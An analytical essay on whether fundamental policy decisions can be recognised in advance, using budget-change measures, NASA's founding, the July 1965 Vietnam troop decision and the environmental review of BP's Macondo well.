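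Anderson and Harbridge argue that researchers should choose the budget level that suits their question. A change in party control of Congress helped predict the size of budget changes only among subaccounts, whereas divided government, with the presidency and Congress held by different parties, mattered only for the larger totals. The rule is sensible for research, but using it to sort decisions requires someone to say first whose decision it is, as with the closure of the village school.

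### Ten per cent a year

The choice of interval causes a similar problem. Suppose an agency with a budget of $100 million grows by 10 per cent every year. Each increase falls just inside Bailey and O'Connor's incremental band. After two years the budget is $121 million, a rise of 21 per cent, which is intermediate. After three years it is $133.1 million, and the rise is non-incremental. After ten years the budget is

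$100 million × 1.10¹⁰ = $259 million,

or 2.59 times its original size. Nobody at any point approved anything but an incremental change.

Changes are measured yearly only because Congress passes budgets once a year. A legislature that budgeted every three years could fund the same agency at the same rate of growth and would classify each decision as non-incremental. With a simple calculation of where the present rate leads in ten years, an official could see early that yearly rises could add up to a large change. But the calculation assumes that the rate will continue, which is only a guess in the first year of a 10 per cent rise. If officials must do it for every agency with a 10 per cent rise, it also becomes much less useful for picking out fundamental decisions.

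Lindblom later argued, according to a summary by the English transport body Travelwest (2020), that the speed of change is the size of the steps multiplied by their frequency, so a quick run of small steps can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one. The example fits this argument, since ten small rises achieve more than one doubling per decade would. The argument is a good defence of small steps as a way of getting things done, but a weaker one of studying only the next step, because the people who approve the tenth rise never compare a $259 million agency with a $100 million one.

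The American government as a whole came close to doing this. By Dempster and Wildavsky's figures, the federal budget grew from about $82 billion in fiscal 1961 to $500 billion in fiscal 1979, or roughly 10 per cent a year. Inflation and a wider definition of the budget explain some of that growth, but on a comparable definition federal spending still rose from 20 per cent of national product to nearly 25.

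Dempster and Wildavsky thought that, of the devices that raised spending, the most important by far was President Nixon's decision, in the budget for fiscal 1972, to abandon the norm that the government should balance its books. They did not trace the rise in spending to any particular large appropriation. The new doctrine allowed the government to spend what would have been justified at full employment, even if actual revenue fell short. If they were right, this was a fundamental decision in Etzioni's sense, because it changed what officials could ask for in every later year. It was also public from the start. But because it was a change of rule, there was no percentage change to measure, and a test based on the size of appropriations would have missed it.

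### Regular and irregular growth

Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky had proposed a different test a year earlier, in *On Change* (1979), subtitled "there is no magic size for an increment". They called a budget process incremental if the yearly change was regular, and non-incremental if it was irregular. By this definition, an agency whose budget grows by 10 per cent every year has an incremental process whether the change is measured over one year or ten, so the choice of interval no longer matters.

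The definition came from their earlier statistical work with Otto Davis on 116 domestic agencies between fiscal 1947 and 1963. In the basic model, the president's request for an agency is last year's appropriation multiplied by a fixed number, and Congress grants a fixed proportion of the request. If the request is always 25 per cent above last year's appropriation and Congress grants 88 per cent of it, the agency grows by 10 per cent a year, because 1.25 × 0.88 = 1.10. Random disturbances push each year's figure a little above or below this.

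For many agencies, the two numbers stayed the same for some years and then changed. The researchers used statistics to find these breaks and searched documents about a selection of them for causes. Some of the breaks seemed accidental, but most followed a particular political event or a wider economic or social one. Dempster and Wildavsky concluded that the process is basically incremental and responds to society's needs only once enough pressure has built up to force an abrupt change.

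This describes budgets better than any percentage band, and it separates Korea from the years that followed without drawing an arbitrary line. However, nobody can apply it on the day of the decision. Suppose Congress gives the agency whose budget usually grows by 10 per cent a 25 per cent rise, from $100 million to $125 million. The rise might be a disturbance, in which case the usual growth resumes and next year's budget is $137.5 million. Or the relationship itself may have changed, and another 25 per cent rise would take the budget to $156.25 million. Next year's figure would only begin to distinguish the two, because it will include a disturbance of its own, so a reliable answer would need several more years of figures.

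In this model, even a disturbance such as a single generous year raises every later budget, because each request starts from what the agency received the year before. Without the generous year, the agency would have had $121 million in the second year instead of $137.5 million. A researcher looking for breaks would be right to ignore that year, but by Etzioni's standard it helped set the context for what followed.

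Regularity can also conceal very large changes. An agency that grew by 40 per cent every year would be perfectly regular, but after ten years it would be almost 29 times its original size. Dempster and Wildavsky answered this kind of complaint by saying that other meanings of "incremental" suit other purposes. They wanted to find where a budget process had changed, so waiting for the data did no harm, but an official who has to decide this week how much study to give a request can't wait.

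Dempster and Wildavsky in effect tried to forecast the breaks. For 53 of the agencies, they added political, economic and social conditions to the model, such as the party balance in Congress, unemployment, recession and war. They estimated the new model on the years through fiscal 1963 and tested it on the next five. It had some success with the abrupt changes, although it predicted Congress's response to a request much better than the request itself. Its predictions improved when they used more years of data. But they called this prediction "after the fact", and a model that links spending to war is of limited use to someone who does not know that a war is coming.

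### The shape of the distribution

Later researchers mostly stopped looking for a cut-off and studied all the changes together. *Policy Punctuations*, a draft chapter on American policy change, begins by noting that the same change can look trivial to one observer and huge to another. To avoid this dispute, it judges each change against the whole pattern of changes in its field.

The reasoning starts with a simple equation, in which this year's policy is last year's plus an adjustment:

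Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If each budget adjustment is the sum of many small and more or less independent influences, the adjustments will form a bell curve. Real budget changes almost never do, because they include more tiny changes, more enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would. According to the chapter, incrementalism therefore can't be the whole explanation, even though most changes are incremental.

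That conclusion is a little too quick, because the equation yields a bell curve only if the adjustments all have similar variance, an assumption stated in a footnote. If budget changes vary little at some agencies and widely at others, the changes at each agency could follow a bell curve, and the pooled changes would still have a tall peak and fat tails. The shape is therefore strong evidence against one uniform incremental process, but weaker evidence that any particular large change broke with the past.

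The approach suggests that officials could compare a proposed change with all past changes in the same field and flag it in advance if it would be among the largest one per cent. Unlike a fixed 30 per cent line, this rule adjusts to volatile programmes and keeps the number of full studies low. The shortage of moderate changes also helps, because fewer decisions than one would expect lie near the line. The rule would easily have flagged the tripling of the defence budget, though the war had already determined the outcome by then.

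Whether the size rule can identify a fundamental decision at its start depends on how the large change comes about. *Policy Punctuations* describes one route as friction, in which institutions resist change until the pressure overcomes them, and then policy jumps. The rule works in this case because the jump is itself a large proposal. Another route is a cascade, in which each change prompts a larger one, often because people are watching and copying each other. The first change in a cascade may be as small as any other, and the rule will then identify the process only once it is well under way.

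### Projects with no small version

In *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975), Paul Schulman attacked incrementalism on different grounds, arguing that some undertakings are indivisible. Like Hogwood and Gunn's fusion reactor, they achieve nothing below a critical mass, which for Schulman included organisation and political support as well as money. The main example was crewed spaceflight. Schulman also thought such projects were unstable, tending to grow or decay because they cannot easily stay at a middle size.

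Spending on the space programme fits the first part of this well. The appropriation for the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) rose from just under $1 billion in fiscal 1961, when President Kennedy called for a landing on the Moon, to $5.1 billion in fiscal 1964, and then levelled off. The evidence for instability is more mixed. The budget began shrinking after the mid-1960s, before anyone had reached the Moon, but NASA still received about $12 billion in fiscal 1990, in that year's dollars.

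Indivisibility is more useful than size for classifying decisions in advance, because people can often see it before they spend the money. They can ask what half the budget would buy. Half the money for a road-repair programme repairs roughly half the roads, but half the money for a lunar landing buys some rockets and a good deal of knowledge, and no landing. NASA's engineers could have answered that question in 1961 without knowing whether the project would succeed. NASA's planners had chosen a lunar landing as the next goal in mid-1959, almost two years before Kennedy did, so some of the work on what it would require had already been done.

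The political side of Schulman's critical mass is much harder to judge beforehand than the technical side. Engineers can estimate how much thrust a rocket needs, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much public enthusiasm will keep Congress funding it for eight years. The test also wrongly counts some small projects as fundamental, because a footbridge is as indivisible as a Moon rocket, yet most footbridges don't set the direction of later decisions.

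Etzioni, however, placed the fundamental decision about space earlier than Kennedy's speech, in 1958, when Congress created NASA. The initial budget was relatively small, but he thought Congress must have known from experience that such a commitment is hard to reverse, and that founding an agency meant committing to further increases. NASA began work that October by absorbing an older aeronautics agency with 8,000 employees and a budget of $100 million. But according to NASA's own later history, "no one could have foreseen the full scope" of what followed.

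These claims are compatible. A member of Congress could have expected the new agency to grow without foreseeing that it would soon spend $5 billion a year. But the tests in this literature would have given that member conflicting results. NASA's first appropriation was about three times the budget it had inherited, so Bailey and O'Connor's bands would have classed it as fundamental at once. As a share of all federal spending it was less than half of one per cent, which looks negligible. Dempster and Wildavsky's test could not have been applied to an agency with no past. Half the money in 1958 would have bought a smaller research agency that could still have done useful work, so the question that identifies the lunar landing as fundamental in 1961 would not have done the same for the founding of NASA.

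## The decision of July 1965 to send more troops to Vietnam

The United States entered the Vietnam War in stages, and Congress never declared war on North Vietnam. In early 1964 American advisers were helping South Vietnam's army fight the Viet Cong, communist-led insurgents whom North Vietnam supplied with men and arms. By late 1965 American troops were fighting the war themselves. At least three points along the way could arguably be called the fundamental decision.

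### The steps

The earliest candidate is the Tonkin Gulf resolution. In August 1964, after reports that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships, President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for authority to "take all necessary measures" against attacks on US forces. The House approved the resolution by 416 votes to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 2. It sent no troops. *The War Bells Have Rung* (Herring 2015), a study of Johnson's taped telephone calls, quotes him admitting in July 1965 that his administration "had no intention of committing this many ground troops" when it sent the resolution to Congress. But by then he was relying on the resolution to avoid asking for another vote.

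A member of Congress could have seen in 1964 that the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution set no upper limit on the forces Johnson might send. But a rule that classed every such resolution as a fundamental decision would have raised false alarms. Congress had passed similarly open resolutions on Formosa in 1955 and the Middle East in 1957, and no large war followed either one.

The next candidate is the bombing and the first combat troops. In January 1965 McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Johnson in a memo that "the time has come for harder choices" (quoted in *Wednesday January 27 1965 Vietnam memo*, 2015). They leaned towards using more military power. In February, after the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, Johnson ordered air strikes, which soon became a sustained bombing campaign against the North. In early March he sent 3,500 Marines to Da Nang to guard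 air bases.

On 1 April President Johnson went further. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 328* (1965) lists 18,000 to 20,000 more support troops, two more Marine battalions and "a change of mission" that allowed the Marines to fight more actively, by going out to look for the enemy. The change of mission required no extra troops, so a rule based on troop numbers would have flagged the increase in support troops before it flagged the change of mission.

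Once there were troops in Vietnam, their presence became a reason to send more. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of a meeting later that April, McNamara argued that more deployments were necessary to avoid serious losses among the forces already there. Johnson was still using this argument in July. The argument was sensible each time, so a government could keep acting on it and enter a war without ever choosing to.

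The last candidate began on 7 June, when General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, cabled Washington asking to more than double his force. McNamara then visited Vietnam. Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson* records that on 20 July he recommended about 175,000 men for 1965, with perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966. On 28 July Johnson announced that the force would grow from 75,000 to 125,000 men and that the monthly draft would rise from 17,000 to 35,000.

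*U.S. Programs in South Vietnam, Nov 1963* (2011), a volume of the Defense Department's secret study known as the Pentagon Papers, describes the seeds of the 1965 decisions as "clearly visible" in the files at least a year earlier. They may have been, but the volume's writers already knew which decisions had followed. The documents from July 1965 were written without that hindsight.

### Ball's memorandum

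George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wanted the United States to get out. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, dated 1 July, Ball (1965) argued that nobody could promise victory "no matter how many hundred thousand" American troops went. His most relevant point for advance classification is that the commitment would become hard to reverse. Large numbers of troops in combat would suffer heavy casualties, after which the government could not stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation. It would have begun "a well-nigh irreversible process", and Ball thought it more likely to end in humiliation than in success. In his view, a compromise would do less damage before the casualties than after them.

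In a companion paper, *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam* (Teaching American History), Ball called this the "last clear chance" to decide. He warned that even at the existing troop level, a substantial number of Americans would die in a fuller combat role, and that their deaths would make withdrawal harder. He proposed a ceiling of 72,000 men, according to extracts in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*.

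In the same extracts, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, is unusually frank about American aims. He gave 70 per cent of the weight to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keeping territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese. These weights strengthen Ball's argument. If the United States was fighting mostly for its reputation, every new deployment raised the stakes, because losing with 175,000 men would look worse than losing with 75,000.

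Johnson had real alternatives on paper. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965* (Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews) describes a meeting that day at which he had several rival proposals, including Ball's. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara (1965) set out three courses: withdraw, hold on with about 75,000 men, or expand. Johnson had faced a narrower choice the previous autumn. According to the Pentagon Papers' *Military Pressures Against NVN* (2011), his advisers had then compromised until every option they gave him involved more pressure on the North.

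Johnson's advisers debated the decision on 21 July. According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, Johnson asked what had happened to require it and what the alternatives were, and called a second session that afternoon so that Ball could make his case. Ball predicted a long war with, at best, a "messy conclusion". He showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public support during the Korean War, and warned that mounting American losses would increase the pressure to strike directly at the North.

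Bundy replied that Ball wanted a radical switch without evidence that it was right, and against everything the government had said and done. He also thought Ball gave no weight to the enemy's losses. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, feared how far the communist powers might go if they saw America abandon a commitment. He didn't expect great casualties unless China entered the war. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared withdrawal to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Johnson asked whether leaving would break the word of three presidents and make the country look like a paper tiger.

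By demanding evidence, Bundy put the burden of proof on Ball, who wanted to stop, as though sending another 100,000 men would leave things as they were. Ball could have made the same demand of McNamara. The argument about commitments was stronger. Withdrawal would also have been hard to reverse, since Ball admitted that South Vietnam would end up under Hanoi's control. A rule that reserves full study for irreversible decisions would have required it here whichever way Johnson was leaning, but he couldn't have used the rule to choose between escalation and withdrawal.

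It is also unclear how much was still undecided when Ball made his case on 21 July. A chronology in the Pentagon Papers lists a cable of 17 July in which McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, told him that Johnson had approved the plan for 34 battalions and would try to push through a call-up of reserves. Herring suspects that some of the deliberation was for show. But Johnson later refused to call up the reserves, so he had not settled everything by 17 July.

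### "Any change in policy whatever"

In private, those making the decision correctly saw it as fundamental. Herring quotes McNamara saying on 22 July that "this is a major change in U.S. policy". The same day Johnson asked whether granting Westmoreland's requests meant "we are in a new war", and whether it was not like "going off the diving board". In June he had told the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, that if the generals got 150,000 men they would need another 150,000, and then another.

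On 28 July 1965, a reporter asked Johnson whether the new forces meant a change in the policy of leaving offensive operations mainly to the South Vietnamese. "It does not imply any change in policy whatever", Johnson answered, according to the transcript republished as *The President's News Conference* (2011). He denied having decided anything new, although in the same appearance he said "this is really war" and warned that there was no quick solution.

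Johnson had already presented a change as continuity in April. The order that changed the Marines' mission also told officials to avoid premature publicity, and said Johnson wanted the changes understood as "gradual and wholly consistent with existing policy". Paul Nitze had similarly presented the build-up proposed in NSC-68 as continuity. In Johnson's case, the instruction on how to describe the changes is in the same document as the decision, a few paragraphs below it.

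The figures Johnson announced were also smaller than those in the plan. On 23 July the CIA's *Communist and Free World Reactions to a Possible US Course of Action* (1965) assumed a force of about 175,000 by 1 November and a call-up of about 225,000 reserves. Johnson announced 125,000 men and said that more would follow. Herring describes the decision as three instalments of 30,000 to 40,000 men each. Added to the 75,000 already there, they come to between 165,000 and 195,000, so McNamara's figure for 1965 was almost unchanged.

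Even so, Johnson's public figures were enough to classify the decision as non-incremental. Going from 75,000 to 125,000 troops is a rise of two-thirds, far above the 30 per cent threshold in Bailey and O'Connor's budget bands. Some journalists already expected a larger total than he announced, and a press report of 26 July in the files of the CIA (1965) gave a forecast of up to 175,000.

Johnson played the decision down because he wanted Congress to finish passing his Great Society social programmes and wanted no new debate on the war. He was also afraid of alarming the Soviet Union and China. He told Senator Richard Russell that calling up the reserves "commits me where I can't get out". The day before the announcement, he talked of having experts look for a way out while McNamara looked for a way to stay in quietly (*Lyndon Johnson and Mike Mansfield on 27 July 1965*, University of Virginia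 Press).

A president who hopes to keep his options open might call a step incremental partly to keep it reversible, which is a better reason than concealment. Announcing a decision as a turning point can make it harder to reverse, because allies, enemies and voters will all hold the government to it. But Ball had warned that casualties would bind the government, and Johnson's modest press conference did nothing to reduce them.

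The episode shows a difficulty with Etzioni's mixed scanning. If fundamental decisions get a broad study and a debate, anyone who wants to avoid the debate has a reason to call the decision incremental. Johnson's advisers discussed sending more troops, but Congress did not. The government had recognised that the decision was fundamental and kept this to itself, so someone who knew only the press conference would conclude that it had failed to recognise it.

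### Counting the warnings

The war went much as Ball had feared. The American force grew to more than 540,000, according to ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections. More than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died, and South Vietnam fell in 1975. Ball's memorandum became famous after the Pentagon Papers leaked in 1971, when Time's *Pentagon Papers* quoted it at length. On a website for history teachers, an editor's introduction to the memorandum calls his warning "prophetic".

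Johnson's many advisers made many predictions, and people remember Ball's memorandum because its prediction came true. This is an objection to reading the episode as a turning point that Ball identified in time and his superiors overruled. A fair assessment would also have to include Ball's failures, and he had a large one only six months later.

In late January 1966, during a pause in the bombing of the North, Ball warned in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that resuming it would "more than likely" bring war with China, probably within six to nine months. He argued this at least as carefully as he had argued for withdrawal. He wrote that bombing acquired a momentum of its own, and that frustration would drive the United States to bomb oil supplies, power stations, airfields and Haiphong harbour. He pointed out that China was building airfields near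 the border, moving fighters south and preparing its population for war. He also reminded Johnson that Washington had confidently misjudged China's intentions in Korea.

Johnson resumed the bombing at the end of the month. American aircraft struck the oil depots that summer and the power stations and airfields in 1967, and mined Haiphong in 1972. Ball had forecast the targets very accurately. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to the North but never went to war with the United States.

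The warning may still have been sound, and it may have done some good. Johnson and McNamara tightly limited the bombing, partly from fear of China, and a warning can look false afterwards because people heeded it. But that doesn't explain why China stayed out even after the Americans had hit everything on Ball's list.

The forecasts of Ball's opponents should be counted too. Rusk was badly wrong about casualties. Johnson told Martin Luther King that if Vietnam fell, Thailand would be next and then the Philippines. Neither became communist after 1975, although defenders of the war can argue that delaying South Vietnam's fall by ten years made the difference. The most accurate forecast in Herring's account came from Clark Clifford, an outside adviser, rather than from Ball. Clifford warned Johnson at Camp David of 500,000 troops and 50,000 dead. These predictions are too few to give anyone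 a meaningful score, and the ones that survive in histories are not a random sample.

The hindsight objection is a good reason not to treat Ball as a prophet, but it has much less force against the claim that people could classify the July decision as fundamental at the time. Ball predicted that the United States would probably fail, and separately judged that a large combat deployment would be very hard to undo. His critics disputed the prediction. McNamara and Johnson agreed with him about the importance of the choice, and said so before anyone knew the outcome. Even if the war had ended in victory within a year, July 1965 would still have been when the United States took over the fighting.

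Even Ball's main prediction was less of a minority view than is often supposed. McNamara, who had won the argument in July, soon thought it about as likely as not to come true, but still asked for more troops. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in 1966, he recalled a report he had written after visiting Vietnam almost a year earlier. He had put the odds at about even that, with all the troops he was then recommending, the war would be a stand-off "at a much higher level of conflict" by early 1967.

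The April change of mission is a harder test than the July decision, which was so large that almost any rule would have identified it as fundamental. By July, 75,000 Americans were already in Vietnam and had to be protected or withdrawn. In April there were far fewer, and a rule that counted any move into offensive combat as fundamental would have identified the new mission at once. Johnson probably understood that it mattered, since he took such trouble to hide it. But only a handful of advisers knew about the order until a State Department spokesman acknowledged it on 8 June, the day after Westmoreland's cable, so hardly anyone else had the chance to apply the rule.

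## Environmental review and the Macondo oil well

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies in the United States to write a detailed statement before taking "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". An agency therefore has to judge whether an action's effects will be significant before they occur. Agencies make this judgement thousands of times a year, although according to the hindsight argument nobody can know the answer in advance. In 2009 one of them made it about Macondo, an exploratory oil well 48 miles off the coast of Louisiana that blew out the following April.

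A decision that significantly affects the environment is not quite the same as what Etzioni called a fundamental decision, since a dam can flood a valley without setting the direction of later policy. The National Environmental Policy Act is still a useful comparison because it defines important decisions by their consequences, which is the hardest kind of definition to apply in advance, and agencies have been applying it for half a century.

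### Three levels of review

An official with a new proposal first checks the agency's list of categorical exclusions. These are classes of action, such as routine maintenance, that normally have no significant effect. If the proposal belongs to a listed class and nothing about it is unusual, the agency does not have to study it further.

If no exclusion fits and the official doubts that the effects will be significant, or can't tell, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study of the likely effects and some alternatives. It ends with either a "finding of no significant impact" or a decision to go on to the third level.

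The third level is the environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers them in a final version and then issues a record of its decision. An agency that expects significant effects can skip the assessment and begin with the statement.

| Level | Share of all reviews | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | About 95% | Days or weeks |
| Environmental assessment | Under 5% | Legal limit of one year |
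| Environmental impact statement | Under 1% | Median of 3.5 years in 2010–2018; legal limit now two years |

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, estimated the shares, and the Government Accountability Office published them in 2014. The median for full statements comes from the Council's count. The time for exclusions comes from *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), a study of energy projects by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group.

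An agency that fully studies fewer than one action in a hundred is doing roughly what Etzioni recommended, whereas a 10 per cent threshold for budget changes would have flagged about half of those changes. The assessment is also a practical answer to the regress argument. But it is not very quick if it takes a year, and agencies could not manage without the list of exclusions, which takes almost no effort to consult.

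### How a class gets onto the list

The list works because an agency studies a class of actions once and then applies the result to every action in it. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026), an agency can review its old assessments of, say, short power lines. If they normally ended with a finding of no significant impact, it can exclude short power lines from then on, perhaps with a limit on length or location. It can also rely on expert opinion or on another agency's experience with similar actions, and it has to keep a written record of its evidence.

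The Council takes "normally" to mean "considerably more often than not". rebuilding.tech's *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy* proposes excluding any class in which more than 70 per cent of similar past projects had no significant impact. This rule is reasonable if the remaining projects do moderate harm. But because it considers only how often harm occurs, it treats a class whose rare failures muddy a stream the same as one whose rare failures ruin a coastline.

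Agencies therefore check each proposal for "extraordinary circumstances", features that might give a normally harmless kind of action a significant effect. Examples are an endangered species on the site or an unusual and poorly understood risk. This check lets an agency reclassify a proposal before committing itself, but only if the agency has thought to list the unusual feature and an official notices it.

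The check is now looser. Under the Council's 2026 guidance, an agency may apply an exclusion despite an extraordinary circumstance if it decides that significant harm is unlikely, or if it changes the project to avoid the harm.

In 2023 Congress wrote categorical exclusions into the Act for the first time, set the time limits for the two longer reviews, and let agencies adopt each other's exclusions, of which there are more than 2,000. The Council's old regulations had defined these exclusions as classes of actions without significant effects "individually or cumulatively". Congress's definition omits those words, although many small actions can add up, as ten budget rises of 10 per cent do. In April 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations, so agencies now follow the Act, their own procedures and the Council's guidance, which has no legal force.

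The Supreme Court then narrowed what a full statement has to cover. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the impact statement for not properly studying the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining at the other end. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should largely defer to the agency on how far a study should go.

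Etzioni would see the extra drilling as a large part of the railway's importance. Agencies may still consider such effects, but the Court now reads the Act as a test of an action's own effects more than of the decisions it leads to.

### How Macondo was approved

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, regulated offshore drilling in 2009. It excluded exploration plans in the central and western Gulf of Mexico from detailed environmental review, with exceptions that included facilities in "relatively untested deepwater" and those using "new or unusual technology".

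The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010), an inquiry into the Macondo approval, dates the exclusions to 1981 and 1986. By the end of 1986, companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water in the Gulf. By 2010 they had drilled 3,754, and drilling technology had changed a great deal in the 1990s, but the Service had never revised the exclusions to reflect these changes.

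The Service did study oil spills, but at earlier stages. In April 2007 it finished two full impact statements, one for its national five-year leasing programme and one for eleven lease sales in the Gulf. In the second, it estimated a 69 to 86 per cent chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more from the central Gulf leases over forty years. Alexander (2011), in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a report for Congress, explains that the Service took 4,600 barrels as the most likely size of such a spill and modelled nothing larger. The Service expected most of the oil to break up before reaching anything sensitive. In October 2007 it wrote an assessment of the sale that included Macondo, relied largely on the earlier statement, and found no new significant impact.

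After buying the lease, BP submitted its *Initial Exploration Plan* in February 2009. The plan proposed two wells in 4,992 feet of water and stated that they involved no new or unusual technology. It included no blowout scenario and stated that none was required. This was apparently correct, because the Service had reduced its information requirements the year before.

The Service accepted the plan as complete on 10 March and approved it 27 days later, on 6 April, within the 30 days the law allowed. Its reviewers looked at shipwrecks, marine sanctuaries and seabed features, but not at spills, because the lease-sale studies had already covered those. The Service's general reasoning, in a document Alexander quotes, was that past studies had shown the effects of common operations to be "negligible to non-existent".

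That classification then carried over to each later step. A second exclusion covered permits to drill any well that an approved plan already described. The Service used it four times for Macondo, including for a permit that noted a change of rig from the Marianas to the Deepwater Horizon. BP applied for the last of these permits on 15 April 2010 and received it the same day.

Relying on earlier studies in this way is called tiering, and it is lawful and usually sensible. But at each stage, an agency can leave the difficult question to another stage. In a case about leases off Alaska, opponents wanted the government to study a spill of 100,000 barrels. A federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that the study could wait until drilling was closer and more was known about the site. At Macondo, drilling was close, but the Service did not study spills because it had already done so at the leasing stage.

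### The inquiries

The Macondo well blew out on 20 April 2010. Eleven men died, the rig sank, and about four million barrels of oil reached the Gulf before BP capped the well in July.

The Council on Environmental Quality finished its inquiry that August. It recommended that the Service review its exclusions because deepwater drilling was becoming more complex and risky, and that future studies cover catastrophic spills even if they were unlikely. The Interior Department restricted its offshore exclusions the same day. The Council did not rule on whether the Service's studies had been adequate, partly because lawsuits were expected.

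The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential inquiry, was harsher. In January 2011 it called the breakdown of environmental review offshore "systemic" and listed the use of exclusions among the causes. It questioned why the Service excluded so many plans in the Gulf and so few elsewhere. If BP had proposed the same well in the eastern Gulf, off Florida, the Service would probably have written an assessment.

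The Commission nevertheless traced the blowout itself to mistakes by BP, by Halliburton, which did the cementing, and by Transocean, which owned the rig. Even without the exclusion, an environmental assessment in the spring of 2009 could not have examined what engineers would decide about the well a year later. It might have led the government to ask how anyone would stop a leak a mile underwater, and to insist on having the equipment ready. An assessment would therefore more likely have shortened the spill than prevented it.

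Even that is uncertain, because the 2007 assessment of the lease sale reused the spill sizes from the earlier statement, and an assessment of BP's plan could easily have done the same.

No court has decided whether the exclusion was lawful or whether one of its exceptions should have applied. Alexander concludes that the Service appears to have followed its own procedure. Houck (2011) is more critical, arguing in *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* that three federal laws, including the National Environmental Policy Act, should have made the government anticipate such a disaster.

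### What the Service already had on file

The argument that the error was avoidable rests on information available before the blowout. BP's own plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. At that rate, the well would have reached the largest spill the Service had modelled, 4,600 barrels, in about forty minutes.

The Service's staff did read this figure. While one group of officials reviewed the exclusion, another compared BP's worst case with its spill response plan, which claimed that the company could handle 300,000 barrels a day, more than the worst case. But the environmental reviewers did not use the comparison, and their documents do not mention the worst-case figure. Legal Planet's *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (2010), a commentary on the Council's report, calls the Service's procedures chaotic and uncoordinated.

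The Service also knew that a deepwater leak might last for months. In an assessment of deepwater drilling in 2000, it had estimated that stopping a blowout could take 60 to 120 days. Multiplying by BP's figure gives

162,000 × 60 = 9.7 million barrels, and 162,000 × 120 = 19.4 million barrels.

Both totals are too high as forecasts because they assume that the flow never slows and that nobody recovers any oil. The actual flow was closer to 60,000 barrels a day, and it lasted 86 days. But an official could have calculated both totals in March 2009, and even a tenth of the lower one is 200 times the spill size the Service had studied.

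There was also a precedent in the Mexican well Ixtoc I, which blew out in the southern Gulf in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. The lease-sale statement discussed Ixtoc when describing oil's effects on turtles and birds, but the Service left it out of its calculation of the likelihood of a large spill because it had happened outside US waters. That was a poor reason to exclude a blowout in the same sea, although there were better ones, such as differences in regulation and equipment.

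A usable rule would have been to look more closely at any excluded plan whose own worst-case spill exceeded the largest spill in the earlier studies. This rule would have flagged the Macondo plan. The Service had both numbers and could have applied the rule without predicting whether Macondo in particular would fail.

The rule would probably have flagged many other deepwater plans too, nearly all of them for wells that caused no trouble. Tiering could have limited the extra work, because the Service could have studied one very large deepwater spill properly and then referred to that study in every later review.

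### A class of mostly safe wells

The best defence of the exclusion is the record. Companies had drilled more than 3,700 deepwater wells in the Gulf without a disaster like this one. By 2009 an engineer could reasonably have denied that 5,000 feet was "relatively untested". The Service's figures for all wells, shallow and deep, were about 7 blowouts for every 1,000 wells started, of which only 21 per cent spilled any oil or drilling fluid:

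7 × 0.21 ≈ 1.5 spills per 1,000 wells.

On those figures, more than 99.8 per cent of wells had no spill from a blowout, so the class would pass a 70 per cent test or almost any other test of what "normally" happens.

A clean record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than it seems. By statisticians' usual rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as 3/n. For 3,750 wells, that is one disaster per 1,250 wells. Companies had been drilling an average of about a hundred deepwater wells a year, so the record was compatible with a disaster about every twelve years. The true rate may have been much lower, but the record alone could not show that.

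Whether such a risk justifies more study depends on the size of the loss. The National Commission put the economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars. If the loss is $20 billion and the rate is one in 1,250, the expected loss is $16 million per well. An assessment that reduced that by only a tenth would be worth $1.6 million, far more than a short study should cost. If the rate were a hundred times lower, the same assessment would be worth $16,000 and probably not be worth doing. The Service could not have said which rate was closer to the truth, and that uncertainty was a reason to study the risk.

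The Service had recognised the gap in its 2000 assessment and called for more research on deepwater blowouts and on where the oil would go. But in the accompanying decision document, it concluded that a release was a "very low-probability event" and that none of the research was urgent enough to hold up drilling. Researchers published several of these studies over the next eight years. The Service cited a Norwegian experiment on how oil rises from the deep but left most of the others out of the 2007 statements.

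The official who applied the exclusion in 2009 therefore made a fairly defensible decision, since the plan belonged to a listed class, the exceptions were vague, and the deadline was short. The avoidable error was leaving the class unchanged as its wells moved into water a mile deep. Keeping the exclusion was the fundamental decision because it set the terms on which officials approved each later plan, but nobody had to make that decision on any particular day. The Council's old rules included a suitable test for new exclusions, whether they might set a precedent for later actions with significant effects, but nothing obliged the Service to apply it again as drilling changed.

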